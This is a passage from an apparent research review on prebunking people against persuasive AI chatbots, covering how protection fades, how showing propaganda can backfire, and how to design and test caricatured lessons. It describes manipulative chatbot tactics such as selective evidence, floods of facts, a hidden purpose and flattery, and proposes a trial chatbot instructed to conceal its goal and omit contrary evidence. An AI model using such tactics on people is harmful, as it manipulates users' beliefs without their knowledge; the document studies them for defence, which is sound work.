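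The explanation preserved the effect best, as the memory model predicts. But rewatching the original video protected people much less than the explanation did, even though it improved quiz scores slightly more. This may be partly due to chance, or the quiz may not measure the kind of memory that matters. The warning video's failure doesn't rule out motivation, because the video did not make people more motivated. John Banas, an inoculation researcher who reviewed the paper, doubted that the warning video could ever have worked, since people who feel threatened still need something to think through.

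### Remembering the joke or remembering the lesson

None of the five experiments varied how vivid or funny the examples were, so they don't directly test whether caricature makes protection last longer. It might if the protection depends on memory, since a leaflet that blames the cycling club for the rain is easier to remember than a paragraph about unsupported blame, and the team recommends making lessons more memorable. But the comparison between experiments is not encouraging. *Bad News*, which uses humorous, exaggerated examples, lost about two thirds of its effect in nine days, a half-life of about five days. The effect of the plain text on climate science lasted better.

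That comparison is not a fair test of humour, because people who read the text learned one fact and were tested on it, while people who played the game learned six techniques and were tested on posts about many subjects. The team thinks specific lessons are easier to remember and make the later attack easier to recognise. If so, protection from a caricature that teaches a general technique may fade faster than protection from a rebuttal of a single claim, however funny the caricature is. The Instagram advertisement about yoga and cancer is a counterexample, since its viewers still did better after five months, though they had chosen to keep watching it.

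The quiz in the video experiments also shows how vividness could mislead a researcher. Some questions asked what the video taught, and at least one asked which example it used, a headline that changed "serious accident" to "horrific accident". A single score therefore combined memory of the example with memory of the lesson. Caricature would probably improve memory of the example, but only memory of the lesson would help with a message that looks nothing like it.

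People may remember a caricature after they have lost the skill it taught. A Marrowby resident could remember for years that the cyclists were coming for her kettle and still not ask what connects the club to the closed shops when a polite chatbot mentions the closures. The skill can also outlast the memory, as it did for the PERIL viewers who forgot the video but kept some of what it taught.

The best remedy may be to make the lesson itself the joke. The line blaming a cycling club for the rain is funny because nothing links the two, and a missing link is what readers should look for in real scapegoating. The capital letters and the kettle are funny too, but remembering them teaches nothing. The chatbot that answers every request for the other side of an argument with 40 more statistics works even better, because nobody can retell the joke without describing the trick.

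A researcher could test people's memory of the joke and of the trick separately a month after the lesson, and see which one predicts resistance to a subtle message. If only memory of the trick does, caricatures should be judged by how well people can explain the trick rather than by how much they laugh.

### When the test is part of the treatment

It is hard to measure how long a lesson lasts because testing people on it can make it last longer. Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2020) found this in *Long-Term Effectiveness of Inoculation Against Misinformation*, which followed *Bad News* players for longer than any earlier study. In their first experiment, players rated posts at regular intervals. Their average reliability rating for fake posts was 3.29 before the game, 2.68 straight after it and 2.49 three months later, so the effect had not faded.

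The second experiment left out the tests in between. Ratings of fake posts fell from 3.14 to 2.64 after the game but had risen to 2.90 two months later, reversing about half of the drop. By then, the difference from people who had played *Tetris* was no longer significant. *Long-term effectiveness of inoculation against misinformation* also reports a third experiment, which found that players were not simply remembering their earlier answers to the same posts.

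Repeated testing may also have prolonged some suspicion of real news. Players in the first experiment trusted real news less after the game, and three months later their ratings had not recovered (5.18, down from 5.71 at the start). Ratings from *Tetris* players also fell, from 5.85 to 5.47, so the tests may have made people warier. In the second experiment, real news ratings fell from 4.62 to 4.23 but recovered to 4.60 over two months. These averages come from very few posts, but they suggest that a design that preserves doubt about fake news can also preserve doubt about real news.

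Capewell, Maertens and colleagues (2024), in *Misinformation interventions decay rapidly without an immediate posttest*, examined the effect of testing people straight after a lesson, using a video with 503 people and a game with 673. Without the test, the effects of both lessons disappeared quickly. The game experiment also provided evidence that the test strengthens people's memory of the lesson. They conclude that people need to rehearse and apply what they learn for it to last.

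This makes some of the most encouraging results on durability harder to trust. PERIL's participants and the people who learned to spot AI-generated faces kept much of what they had learned, but both groups had taken earlier tests. Zerback and colleagues, by contrast, found no protection left after two weeks. If a campaign only shows people a video in their feed, its organizers should expect results closer to those from studies without an earlier test.

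It also suggests an inexpensive improvement. A caricature could come with a short quiz in which people judge two or three new messages and learn whether they were right. McLaren and Suret's experiments with faces also supported this. The drawback is that many more people will watch a 30-second advertisement than will stay to answer questions about it.

### Protection fades, and so does persuasion

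Chatbots' influence on opinion also wears off. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the original shift remained a month after people talked with GPT-4o. The immigration chatbot kept 57% of its effect after five weeks. In the 2026 experiments with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 15% of the original, after a median of ten months.

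Some shifts do not fade on this schedule. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports a small experiment with about 50 people in which a chatbot tried to change their moral judgements. Its effect, compared with a neutral chatbot's, was about as large after two weeks as right after the conversation.

The text lesson on climate science kept 38% of its effect after 29 days, close to the share of GPT-4o's effect that remained after a month. Even so, someone who starts talking to a chatbot weeks after the lesson faces the chatbot's full persuasive effect with only part of the lesson's protection left.

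Suppose a chatbot would normally move people by ten points, a lesson halves that effect, and the protection fades at the same rate as the text lesson's. Someone would move by 5 points if they talked to the chatbot straight after the lesson, by 7.4 points if they did so eight days later, and by 8.1 points after 29 days. One booster would bring the 29-day figure down to about 6.8. But an attacker trying to win a vote needs the chatbot's effect to last only until polling day, and can start the conversation the week before.

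These figures are based on how quickly the effect of a lesson about climate science faded, because no published experiment appears to have measured how long protection against a persuasive chatbot lasts. Orchinik and Rand showed their warning just before the chat, measured opinions just after it and did not follow people up. Their study therefore doesn't show whether a warning still helps if the chat comes a week later. It also doesn't show whether people who resisted a chatbot at the time stay unpersuaded, or remember its statistics after they have forgotten the warning. Poonsiriwong and colleagues point out that it is also unclear how well prebunking carries over to conversations, since most of the evidence comes from posts, articles and videos, where people do not have to act while manipulative and helpful messages alternate.

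Answering the first question would take a large trial. As estimated earlier, detecting a two-point difference between caricatured and realistic examples takes about 2,500 people for each combination of lesson and chatbot. If that difference faded to 38% of its size after a month, it would be about 0.8 points, and detecting it would take nearly seven times as many people, or about 17,000 per combination. Even more would have to start the trial, since around half of the participants in the month-long text and game experiments did not finish. A first study could reasonably just compare people who had a lesson with people who had none, with the chatbot conversation either the same day or a month later.

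A notice on the chat page avoids the problem of fading protection, because people read it every time they start a conversation. But someone who runs a chatbot to manipulate people will not put up an honest notice unless the law or the platform forces them to. In conversations with those chatbots, people would have to rely on a lesson they took weeks earlier.

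## How can showing people propaganda backfire?

A lesson's protection fades within weeks, but its side effects may last longer. Even a caricature exposes people to propaganda, and some may remember the claim but forget the refutation, or come away doubting things that are true. The best-supported risk is distrust of genuine material, which several randomised experiments have found. There is also solid evidence for the mechanism by which the examples themselves could persuade people, but a clear refutation seems to prevent most of the harm. Examples separated from their explanations have done serious damage, though the evidence consists of a few real cases. Very little research tests whether a caricature can turn people against a sound argument, and the evidence that it gives people false confidence is only indirect.

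### Distrust of genuine material

Reanalyses of *Bad News* found that the game could make players more suspicious of true posts as well as false ones. *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) found that warnings about AI fakes can have the same effect. In its first experiment, 1,396 Americans watched an actor playing a politician who wanted a law making doctors try essential oils on cancer before conventional medicine. Half saw the real recording and half saw a deepfake of it. Some people in each half also read a warning that computers can now make people appear to say things they never said. Everyone then rated how far they agreed that the video was a deepfake, on a seven-point scale.

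The warning raised that rating by 0.5 points for the fake video and by 0.73 points for the real one. The difference between the two increases was not statistically significant, but the warning did not help people tell the videos apart. In the second experiment, 1,925 people who knew that Mitt Romney was a Republican watched a genuine clip from 2002 in which he promised to protect abortion rights. The warning raised the share who thought the clip was a deepfake from 24% to 35%. The share who later accepted that Romney had ever supported access to abortion fell by 14 percentage points, so the warning left some people wrong about his record.

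The experiment was a hard test for any warning because, even without one, people could not tell the real video of the actor from the fake. The warning gave no advice on telling them apart, so it could only change people's general suspicion. Ternovski and colleagues caution against applying the result to every way of informing people, and cite research in which training improved detection somewhat. In a column for The Conway Daily Sun, a researcher describes a study in which both written information and interactive games made people better at spotting political deepfakes. A caricature at least gives people something specific to look for. The risk is that true messages can have that feature too, as the shopkeeper's furious post about her rent does.

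In a 2020 experiment that Ternovski and colleagues build on, Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick used something very close to a caricatured dose of AI propaganda. It was a 2018 deepfake by BuzzFeed and the comedian Jordan Peele, in which Barack Obama insults Donald Trump in crude language. Halfway through, a split screen reveals Peele doing the voice, and the video ends with a warning about deepfakes. Vaccari and Chadwick showed 2,005 British adults either the whole video or one of two clips that left out the reveal. They then asked whether Obama had ever insulted Trump in those words.

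| Version | Yes | Don't know | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-second clip, no reveal | 14.9% | 35.1% | 50.0% |
| 26-second clip, no reveal | 16.4% | 36.9% | 46.7% |
| Whole video, with the reveal | 16.9% | 27.5% | 55.6% |

Leaving out the reveal made more people unsure about the insult, but it did not make more people believe it. People who were unsure also reported less trust in news on social media. This indirect effect was tiny, about 0.015 points on a question with four possible answers, and the clips had no direct effect on trust. Because everyone saw some version of the video, the experiment cannot show whether watching the full video made people trust news more or less than watching nothing. It does suggest that an explanation limits the damage, although about one in six people who saw the reveal still answered yes. Some of them may have been thinking of what Obama might say in private.

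*Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) tested more ordinary remedies on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Participants read mock Facebook posts containing fact-checks, tips for judging news, or news coverage of misinformation, each in two styles. They then rated the accuracy of true and false claims. In the United States, five of the six versions lowered belief in false claims, by 0.14 to 0.37 points on the rating scale. Four of the six also lowered belief in true claims, by 0.10 to 0.13 points. Only the fact-checks widened the gap between belief in true claims and belief in false ones.

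One set of tips taught people to notice bias in how news is presented, which is close to a lesson on manipulation, though none of these posts was an inoculation. In both the United States and Poland, the tips made people more sceptical of true claims and did not reliably reduce belief in false ones. In Hong Kong, where the sample was younger, no remedy had a reliable effect. When Hoes and colleagues surveyed the American participants again a week later, all the effects, good and bad, had disappeared.

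Distrust can also do harm without any lesson. MIT Technology Review's *The biggest threat of deepfakes isn't the deepfakes themselves* describes a video of Gabon's president that his critics suspected was a deepfake. A week later, soldiers cited the video when they attempted a coup. Forensic analysts never found any sign of manipulation. Ternovski and colleagues mention Trump supporters who called his January 2021 concession video a deepfake. They worry that politicians will disown real recordings by pointing out that deepfakes exist. A campaign that makes fakes famous could make that excuse easier to believe.

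But warnings differ in content and effect. The short paragraph that Orchinik and Rand showed people before a chatbot conversation reduced persuasion and barely changed trust in AI. It explained what a persuasive model might do, whereas the deepfake warning mostly told people to worry.

### When the dose persuades

People tend to rate a statement as truer when they have encountered it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that a repeated statement is easier to process, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*. After they corrected for signs of publication bias, repetition raised truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations. The effect was smaller for headlines, at 0.17.

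What happens when people first see a statement matters a great deal:

| First encounter with the statement | Effect of repetition, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| No sign of whether it is true | 0.43 |
| A sign that it is true | 0.70 |
| A sign that it is false | −0.18 |
| People simply read or hear it | 0.47 |
| People do an unrelated task with it | 0.42 |
| People judge whether it is true | 0.10 (not reliably above zero) |

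The third row best addresses the worry about repetition, because a dose always comes with a refutation. On average, people who had learned that a statement was false later rated it as less true than a new one. These averages come from different studies and are not adjusted for other differences between them, so the reversal is less certain than it looks. In the few studies that used only a label, it made no reliable difference. General warnings that some statements might be false did not reliably help either. Feedback that told people a statement was false worked better.

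Having people judge whether a claim is true when they first see it also reduces the effect. Both experiments in *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure* found this with news headlines, though the first was too small to be conclusive. Ye and colleagues note that this protection seems to wear off after about two days, so quizzing people on the sample propaganda would not protect them against its claim for long.

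Absurdity offers some protection too, because repetition does not reliably make extremely implausible statements seem truer. But a caricature usually contains a plausible claim as well. The Marrowby leaflet blames the cycling club for both the rain and the closed shops, and three shops really did close. Ye and colleagues also found that repetition can make a statement seem truer even when people later meet only its gist in different words. A resident who has forgotten the leaflet could therefore find the chatbot's gentle hint about the club oddly familiar.

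PERIL's video on collective blame made the antisemitic claim slightly more credible to viewers, which is the most direct sign that a dose of propaganda can backfire. Mockery can also harm its target even when nobody believes the content. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* reports experiments in the United States and the Netherlands in which deepfakes hurt politicians' reputations even among viewers who realised the videos were fake. Those videos were meant to look real and came without a lesson, but the result is still a good reason to invent the target of a caricature instead of using a real group.

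A second worry is that people will forget the warning but remember the message. During the Second World War, researchers led by Carl Hovland showed American soldiers an army propaganda film. Its effect on some opinions was larger after nine weeks than after five days, perhaps because the soldiers had stopped connecting the message with its dubious source. This became known as the sleeper effect, and it proved so hard to reproduce that a 1974 paper was titled "Is It Time to Lay the Sleeper Effect to Rest?"

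*The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) pooled the available studies of the sleeper effect, in which people become more persuaded by a message over time. The effect appeared when both the arguments and the reason to doubt them had made a strong impression at first, and it was stronger when the reason for doubt came after the message. A caricatured dose meets neither condition well, because its arguments persuade hardly anyone to begin with and its forewarning comes first. The sleeper effect should be more of a problem for realistic doses, especially if all the explanation comes at the end.

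However, the benefit of warning people first did not last in *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* by Grady, Ditto and Loftus (2021). They showed people 12 true headlines and three invented ones, and identified the invented ones as false before, during or after people read them. Two weeks later, 418 people rated headlines again, this time without warnings. People warned in advance had at first believed the false headlines much less, by 1.28 points out of five when the story suited their politics, but after two weeks they were no better off than people who had learned the truth afterwards. On average, participants marked 1.36 of the three invented headlines as true, although they had been told that all three were false.

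The headlines were far more dangerous than a caricature because the team had picked the most believable ones from a pilot. Everyone also received a warning of some kind, so the study cannot show how much people would have believed without one. The warning was a single sentence that did not explain what was wrong with the story.

*Debriefing works* (Greene and Murphy, 2023) found better results with a fuller explanation. Readers of an Irish news site saw two of four invented stories about COVID-19, such as one claiming that heavy coffee drinkers had milder symptoms, and then received a detailed debriefing that corrected them. A week later, the 1,547 people in the follow-up believed those stories less than before and were less likely to report false memories of the events in them. The stories' small effects on their health plans had disappeared. They also believed new invented stories less,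 which could mean better judgement or just more suspicion. For ethical reasons, every participant received the debriefing, so part of the decline might have happened without it.

Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported in 2010 that correcting political misperceptions had sometimes strengthened them, which became known as the backfire effect. Later researchers have mostly failed to find it. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter looked for it on 52 issues, with more than 10,000 participants, and found no correction that caused it. Researchers still argue about whether the effect ever occurs, but it is a weak reason to avoid refuting propaganda, and a more realistic problem is that people forget the refutation.

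### When the dose loses its explanation

In April 2018, a video spread on WhatsApp in India showing two men on a motorbike snatching a child from a street cricket game. It came from a public education film made in Pakistan to warn parents about abductions. Someone had cut the part where one of the men gets off the bike and holds up a sign telling viewers to look after their children. The clip set off eight weeks of mob violence that killed at least nine people.

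A caricature would have been harder to mistake for the truth than this realistic film, but people do fall for things that look absurd to others. LLRX's *Election misinformation & AI disclaimer wording* (2024) describes an AI image of Trump wading through floodwater to help victims of Hurricane Helene. People shared the post more than 166,000 times. Some Facebook users insisted the image was real, while others pointed out the distorted hands. LLRX also describes a fake recording in which Kamala Harris calls herself the "ultimate diversity hire". Its maker presented it as a parody, but Elon Musk reposted it without saying so.

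The Obama experiment is the nearest controlled test, and its result is fairly reassuring. Removing the explanation increased doubt but not belief. But the experiment used only one clip with one outrageous line, and many people know Obama's manner. Familiarity wouldn't protect readers of a leaflet about a local cycling club in the same way, since few would know what the club had or hadn't done.

AI makes the problem worse by producing more examples that could be clipped. A team making one film can check how each scene would look on its own, but nobody will check every leaflet when a model writes a new one for each town. According to The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026), more than two dozen American states have laws on political deepfakes at election time, but most only require political actors to disclose that they used AI. These laws offer little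 help, because anyone who crops out an explanation can crop out a disclosure too. It is better to make the example useless by itself, for instance by writing the explanation across the picture instead of below it.

The generator is a separate risk. The system that wrote the strident leaflet about Marrowby could write the polite version just as easily if given different instructions. In Goldstein and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3's propaganda was as persuasive as real covert propaganda after a little human editing. A public tool for making practice propaganda would let users produce that kind of material by changing one setting.

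Teaching examples add little danger by themselves, because anyone who wants propaganda can already ask an ordinary chatbot. The operators of DC Weekly needed nothing more specialised than GPT-3. The added danger comes from what educators might build to get their examples, such as a model stripped of its refusals or a library of messages sorted by how well they work. A team that keeps the examples viewers find most engaging and asks the model for more like them may also gradually select for persuasiveness without meaning to, much as the reward model in the 2025 chatbot experiments was designed to do.

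### When the caricatured argument is sound

Inoculation protects false beliefs as well as true ones. McGuire's refutations, for instance, helped students hold on to the belief that everyone should have a chest X-ray every year. Doctors no longer recommend yearly chest X-rays for healthy people. The students would have resisted an honest case against the practice as much as a dishonest one.

Caricature makes this mistake easier because people also use exaggeration to misrepresent their opponents. Some residents of Marrowby have fair reasons to oppose the Saturday closure, such as longer bus journeys or a shop that depends on customers who drive, but the leaflet makes the opposition look like people who blame cyclists for rain. Someone who has laughed at it may mistake a shopkeeper's question about her takings for scaremongering. McGuire's credibility ratings suggest this could happen, since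 refuting some objections also made his students doubt others that nobody had answered.

Propagandists can use inoculation deliberately. A leader who expects a damaging report can warn followers that hostile journalists are about to attack, then present a ridiculous version of the charge and refute it. Some politicians' talk about "fake news" works in a similar way. In a 2019 experiment by Emily Van Duyn and Jessica Collier, reading such talk lowered people's trust in the media and made them more likely to disbelieve real news. The experiment did not include a refutation, as a full inoculation would, but it shows that a warning alone can have these effects.

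People can also be inoculated against inoculation, so that it protects them less. *Inoculation Theory*, a briefing held in a US defence archive, lists this among the method's recent uses. John Banas and Gregory Miller tested it in 2013 with 312 people, using a 40-minute chapter of *Loose Change*, a film claiming that the US government was behind the September 11 attacks. Participants who first read a message refuting the film resisted it better than those who did not, but the refutation gave less protection to participants who had already read a warning about the inoculation itself.

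A propagandist could do the same to a caricatured lesson, and the caricature would make it easy. The warning might be, "They will show you a stupid cartoon of what we believe, because they can't answer what we really say." Anyone who then saw the shouting leaflet would see the prediction come true. A lesson that used a real leaflet, or gave the opponents' best argument alongside the trick, would be harder to dismiss this way. Nobody appears to have compared the two kinds of lesson.

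How much a caricature leads people to distrust sound arguments also depends on how well its lesson carries over to less obvious cases. If practice on absurd examples does little to help people resist subtle manipulation, it probably won't make them much more resistant to careful, honest arguments either. A lesson strong enough to change how people hear a fluent chatbot would also change how they hear a fair-minded neighbour, so the risk grows with the benefit. The risk is smallest when the lesson targets a method that is wrong whoever uses it, such as blaming a group without evidence, and takes no side on the issue being argued.

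### Expecting manipulation to look absurd

People who have practised on blatant propaganda leaflets may conclude that they would notice any manipulation. They might then talk more freely with a persuasive chatbot than they would have without the practice. Seeing many blatant examples might also shift people's standards for what counts as manipulation, but this overconfidence could develop even if their standards stayed the same.

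Studies designed to answer other questions suggest that people are poor judges of how well they defend themselves against manipulation. People judging faces were about as confident when wrong as when right, self-rated AI knowledge did not predict who resisted Fan and colleagues' persuasive agent, and listeners in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments had little sense of how many false claims they had heard. A lesson that makes people feel better defended than they are could therefore do harm.

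Overconfidence can also lead people to mistake real videos for fakes. Ternovski and colleagues describe a Pennsylvania woman whom police accused of making a deepfake of high school cheerleaders vaping. The officer who arrested her said he had relied on his "naked eye", but forensic experts found no evidence of manipulation.

The evidence on prebunking itself is a little more encouraging, because confidence rose only among the *Bad News* players who had changed in the intended direction. But some of those players may simply have begun to doubt everything.

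Researchers could measure overconfidence directly by asking people, after the lesson but before the chatbot conversation, how far they expect the chatbot to move their views, and comparing their answers with how far they actually move. Suppose people without a lesson expect to move 4 points and move 10, while people trained on caricatures expect to move 1 point and move 9. The lesson would have made them slightly harder to persuade, but they would underestimate the chatbot's effect by 8 points instead of 6. Whether that matters depends on what they do next, which researchers could test by letting people choose whether to talk to the chatbot, how long to stay and whether to check its claims. In the trials so far, researchers had everyone talk to the chatbot, so a lesson that slightly reduced persuasion but made people more willing to have the conversation would have looked like a success.

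## What would a defence using caricatured AI propaganda require?

To be useful, a caricature would have to teach the tricks that capable chatbots use, reach enough people, and protect them better than a paragraph of plain warning does. It would do little good if it made people slightly harder to persuade but more willing to chat with a persuader. The existing evidence is enough to sketch a useful caricature, but many of the details will remain guesses until someone tests them.

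### What the dose should contain

A caricature that looks like a leaflet in capital letters would teach people to recognise the wrong tactics. The most persuasive chatbots presented many facts for one side, and the most effective tactic in the Paris trip experiment was flattery. People were also much harder to persuade once they knew that a chatbot was trying to change their minds. These findings suggest four tactics to exaggerate, shown here with a chatbot that opposes closing Ferry Road.

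| Tactic | Caricature | Realistic version | Question to teach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective evidence | Asked for one argument in favour, it gives 40 more against | It cites bus delays and leaves out towns where trade improved | What is the best evidence on the other side? |
| A flood of plausible facts | It recites 300 figures about kerbs and demands an answer | It makes a dozen claims per reply, few of them about Ferry Road | Which one or two facts would settle this, and are they right? |
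| Hidden purpose | It swears it is neutral under a banner reading "STOP THE CLOSURE" | It offers to help her think, on instructions to turn her against the plan | Who set this up, and what do they want from me? |
| Flattery | It calls her the wisest person in Marrowby for asking the time | It praises her practical mind, then adds that practical people oppose the plan | Would this convince me without the compliment? |

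Writers also need a way to check that an example contains its tactic. Yue and colleagues wrote rules for recognising each of their 15 strategies. "Authority faking", for example, means borrowing someone else's endorsement instead of giving a reason, and "doubling down" means refusing to admit any weakness after the user points out an error. Some of these rules depend on the model's private reasoning as well as its reply, but a resident of Marrowby sees only the reply. The dose should therefore teach signs that are visible in the conversation. Doubling down is a good one because she can point out a mistake and see whether the model admits it.

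The lesson should move quickly from caricature to realistic cases, using matched pairs like those suggested earlier, in which people pick the manipulative message and then see the answer. There might be six pairs, for example, with the same number of facts in both messages of each pair. Only the first pair would be absurd. By the last, both messages would be polite and accurate, and the manipulative one would differ only in what it left out. The exercise would have to include a one-page summary of all the evidence about Ferry Road so that people could see the omission. In some pairs both messages should be fair, or people will learn to expect manipulation in every pair.

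The explanation after each answer should be short, with more detail for anyone who wants it. Smith and colleagues tried several formats in interviews with 12 people before their main experiment. Participants liked brief tags under each message and found three broad kinds of pressure (emotional, cognitive and social) easier to grasp than a list of 17 tactics. They rarely used a side panel listing everything the software had detected and described it as overwhelming.

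An advertisement has to explain the propaganda before showing it, or most viewers would see only the propaganda. Van der Linden and colleagues reported 472,612 plays of their 19-second Instagram video. Of these, 86% ended in under five seconds, and only 132 plays reached the 95% mark.

A defence used in the European Union would also have to follow its rules on labelling AI content. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) are not binding, but they explain how the Commission interprets the EU's AI law. An AI picture counts as a deepfake only if it could pass as authentic, so the Commission excludes a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower. A cartoon cyclist stealing a kettle would probably be exempt too, but the publisher of a realistic example that cloned a councillor's voice would have to disclose that AI made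 it. Satire can carry a more discreet label, but the stricter rule applies to works that both inform and entertain, which probably include lessons about propaganda.

AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest also needs a label, unless a person has reviewed its substance, including the facts, and someone takes editorial responsibility. Correcting the spelling is not enough. This makes generating a new leaflet for every town less appealing, because the organisers would have to review each one properly or label it. Labelling looks like the easier choice, since people in PERIL's study learned as much from the labelled AI presenter as from the human one.

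Boosters should repeat the explanation and give people a few new messages to judge. The first could come about a week later, and another shortly before an event such as a vote.

### What an advertising budget buys

The Instagram campaign paid $8.25 per thousand impressions (appearances of the advertisement on a screen), and most impressions taught nobody anything. The table starts with the number of impressions $100,000 would buy and works down to the number of people who would still remember the lesson a month later.

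| Stage | Rate | Where the rate comes from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impressions | $8.25 per thousand | Measured | 12.1 million |
| People reached | 2.4 impressions each | Measured | 5.1 million |
| People who watch at least half | 12% | Measured | 617,000 |
| People who learn to name the trick | 21% or 5% of viewers | Assumed | 130,000 or 31,000 |
| People who can still name it a month later | 38% of learners | Assumed | 49,000 or 12,000 |

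The 21% is the whole gap in the Instagram poll, which probably overstates the video's effect, and the 5% is the smaller gain from the YouTube trial. The 38% comes from the text lesson on climate science and may be too pessimistic for short videos. The calculation also assumes that prices and viewing rates would stay the same in a campaign nearly 14 times as large. On these assumptions, the campaign would cost between about $2 and $8.50 for each person who still remembers the trick after a month.

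Remembering a trick's name is easier than resisting a chatbot that uses it, so it is generous to assume that the advertisement at first protects each viewer by about two points out of 100, as Orchinik and Rand's warning did. If 38% of this protection is left after a month, and only 12% of the people reached are viewers, the average benefit across everyone reached is 2 × 0.38 × 0.12, or about 0.09 points. The same warning on the chat page would give two points to everyone who starts a conversation, about 22 times as much. It would also need no advertising budget, but the chatbot's operator would have to cooperate.

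Exaggeration might help most by getting people to watch. Van der Linden and colleagues tested three versions of their video before the campaign, and the share of plays that reached the halfway point ranged from 4.9% to 14.1%. If a funny caricature raised the share of people who watch from 12% to 24%, the cost per learner would halve even if the lesson taught no better. Reaching the same viewers again is also cheap, because the follow-up poll needed about 1.05 impressions per person. At the same price, one booster for all 617,000 viewers would cost about $5,400. If 12% of them watched it, that would be about 74,000 people.

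Organisers probably could not buy these advertisements on Instagram in the EU. Its owner, Meta, stopped delivering political, electoral and social issue advertisements there on 6 October 2025, citing the EU's new rules on political advertising (*Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU*, 2025). The British team had Meta's approval to run social issue campaigns, which suggests that Meta would treat a prebunk as a social issue advertisement. Organisers could still post the video without paying to promote it.

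### Designing the missing trial

The trial outlined earlier compared an unrelated lesson with caricatured, realistic and graded ones. Adding a fifth group that gets the plain warning lets researchers see what each part of the lesson contributes.

| Group | What people receive | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | A task on an unrelated subject | How far the chatbot moves people without any defence |
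| Plain warning | Orchinik and Rand's paragraph | Whether a warning works without examples |
| Caricature | The warning, then exaggerated pairs | Whether exaggerated practice adds anything to the warning |
| Realistic specimen | The warning, then realistic pairs | Whether exaggeration helps or hurts |
| Graded sequence | The warning, then pairs that go from absurd to subtle | Whether the order of examples matters |

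The last three groups would judge the same number of pairs, so extra feedback could not explain a better result for the graded sequence.

Half of each group would then talk with a manipulative model and half with an accurate, helpful one. The manipulative model's instructions could be based on the fact-heavy ones that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr reused, which already tell the chatbot to conceal its goal. Researchers would add instructions to flatter the user and leave out contrary evidence. The helpful model would state its purpose, give the evidence on both sides and correct mistakes. Including this model would show whether a lesson also makes people more resistant to good advice, as the tutorial by Fan and colleagues may have done.

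A change in opinion alone would not show whether people had judged well, since good evidence should change minds. The study could include some invented disputes, such as the one in Marrowby, for which the researchers write all the evidence. A separate group would read the whole file without talking to a chatbot, and its average opinion would be the benchmark. A good lesson should leave people closer to that benchmark after the manipulative conversation and no further from it after the helpful one. The other disputes should be real policy questions, because people may hold opinions about an invented town less firmly.

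The number of participants depends on how widely their answers vary. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr report that their intent disclosure reduced persuasion by 6.77 points, or d = 0.25. The statistic d is the difference divided by the standard deviation, so the standard deviation is 6.77 ÷ 0.25, or about 27 points. Suppose the smallest difference worth detecting between two lessons is 2.5 points, about a fifth of what their chatbot achieved against people who saw no notice. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs:

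n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 27² ÷ 2.5² ≈ 1,830 people

The earlier estimate of 2,500 assumed a smaller difference, two points. Researchers can reduce the number of participants they need by adjusting for the opinions people held before the conversation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr assumed, when planning their study, that those opinions would explain 45% of the variation in final opinions. Multiplying 1,830 by the remaining 55% gives about 1,000 per group.

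Testing whether a lesson works better against the manipulative model than against the helpful one takes more people, because it compares two differences instead of two averages. This doubles the statistical noise, so detecting a 2.5-point difference takes about 2,000 people per group. With five lessons and two models, 20,000 people would have to finish the same-day part of the trial. If about 10% dropped out, as in Orchinik and Rand's second study, the trial would have to recruit about 22,000.

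The test after a month should use people who did not take the early test, because taking that test can prolong the effect. By then, the differences between lessons would probably be too small to detect. But if a lesson at first removed half of a 12.6-point shift, as the intent disclosure did, about 2.4 points of protection would remain. With 1,000 people per group, the study would have nearly an 80% chance of detecting that difference from no lesson. If half the participants dropped out, filling ten groups of that size would mean recruiting another 20,000 people.

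Researchers would therefore recruit about 42,000 people for the whole trial, a little over half as many as took part in the 2025 British experiments. They would need more people to test many pairs of lessons with strict correction for chance findings.

Dropouts could distort the results as well as shrink the groups. In the second study by Orchinik and Rand, 7.9% of people who received no warning dropped out after being assigned to a group, compared with 11.6% of those who received the specific warning. That gap could be due to chance, but if suspicious people left more often, those who stayed would make the original group look easier to persuade than it was.

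EU rules require that people be told when they are talking to an AI, but the European Commission exempts systems that researchers develop and use solely for scientific research. A chatbot built for the trial could therefore go unlabelled, although research ethics would still apply. A practice chatbot that later opened to the public would lose the exemption.

### Rules for chatbots and the people who run them

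An alternative to training individuals is to require chatbots to disclose that they are AI. Since 2 August 2026, the EU has required providers of AI systems to ensure that people know when they are dealing with one, unless it is obvious. The European Commission's *Article 50* sets out this rule and also requires deployers, the organisations that use AI systems, to disclose deepfakes and AI-written text on matters of public interest, with the exceptions described earlier.

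None of this requires anyone to disclose what a chatbot is trying to make people believe, which is the kind of disclosure that worked in the British experiment. The rule on public-interest text covers only published text. The Commission's guidelines say that it does not apply to a chatbot's news summary that only the person who asked can see, so it presumably does not apply to an argument tailored to one resident either.

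The guidelines do go further for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making bookings or negotiating. An agent must disclose that it is an AI and whom it is acting for. If a canvassing chatbot had to do the same, a Marrowby resident would learn that it was working for opponents of the closure, which is much of what a disclosure of intent would tell her.

The EU's regulation on political advertising is closer to what the persuasion experiments support. According to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*, political advertisements must carry clear labels showing, for example, who paid for them, what they cost and which audience they target. The regulation has applied in full since 10 October 2025, and the Commission opened a pilot public archive of online political advertisements on 12 October 2026. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that the regulation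 does not cover chatbots, but they propose using the same approach to make campaigns disclose a chatbot's purpose and instructions.

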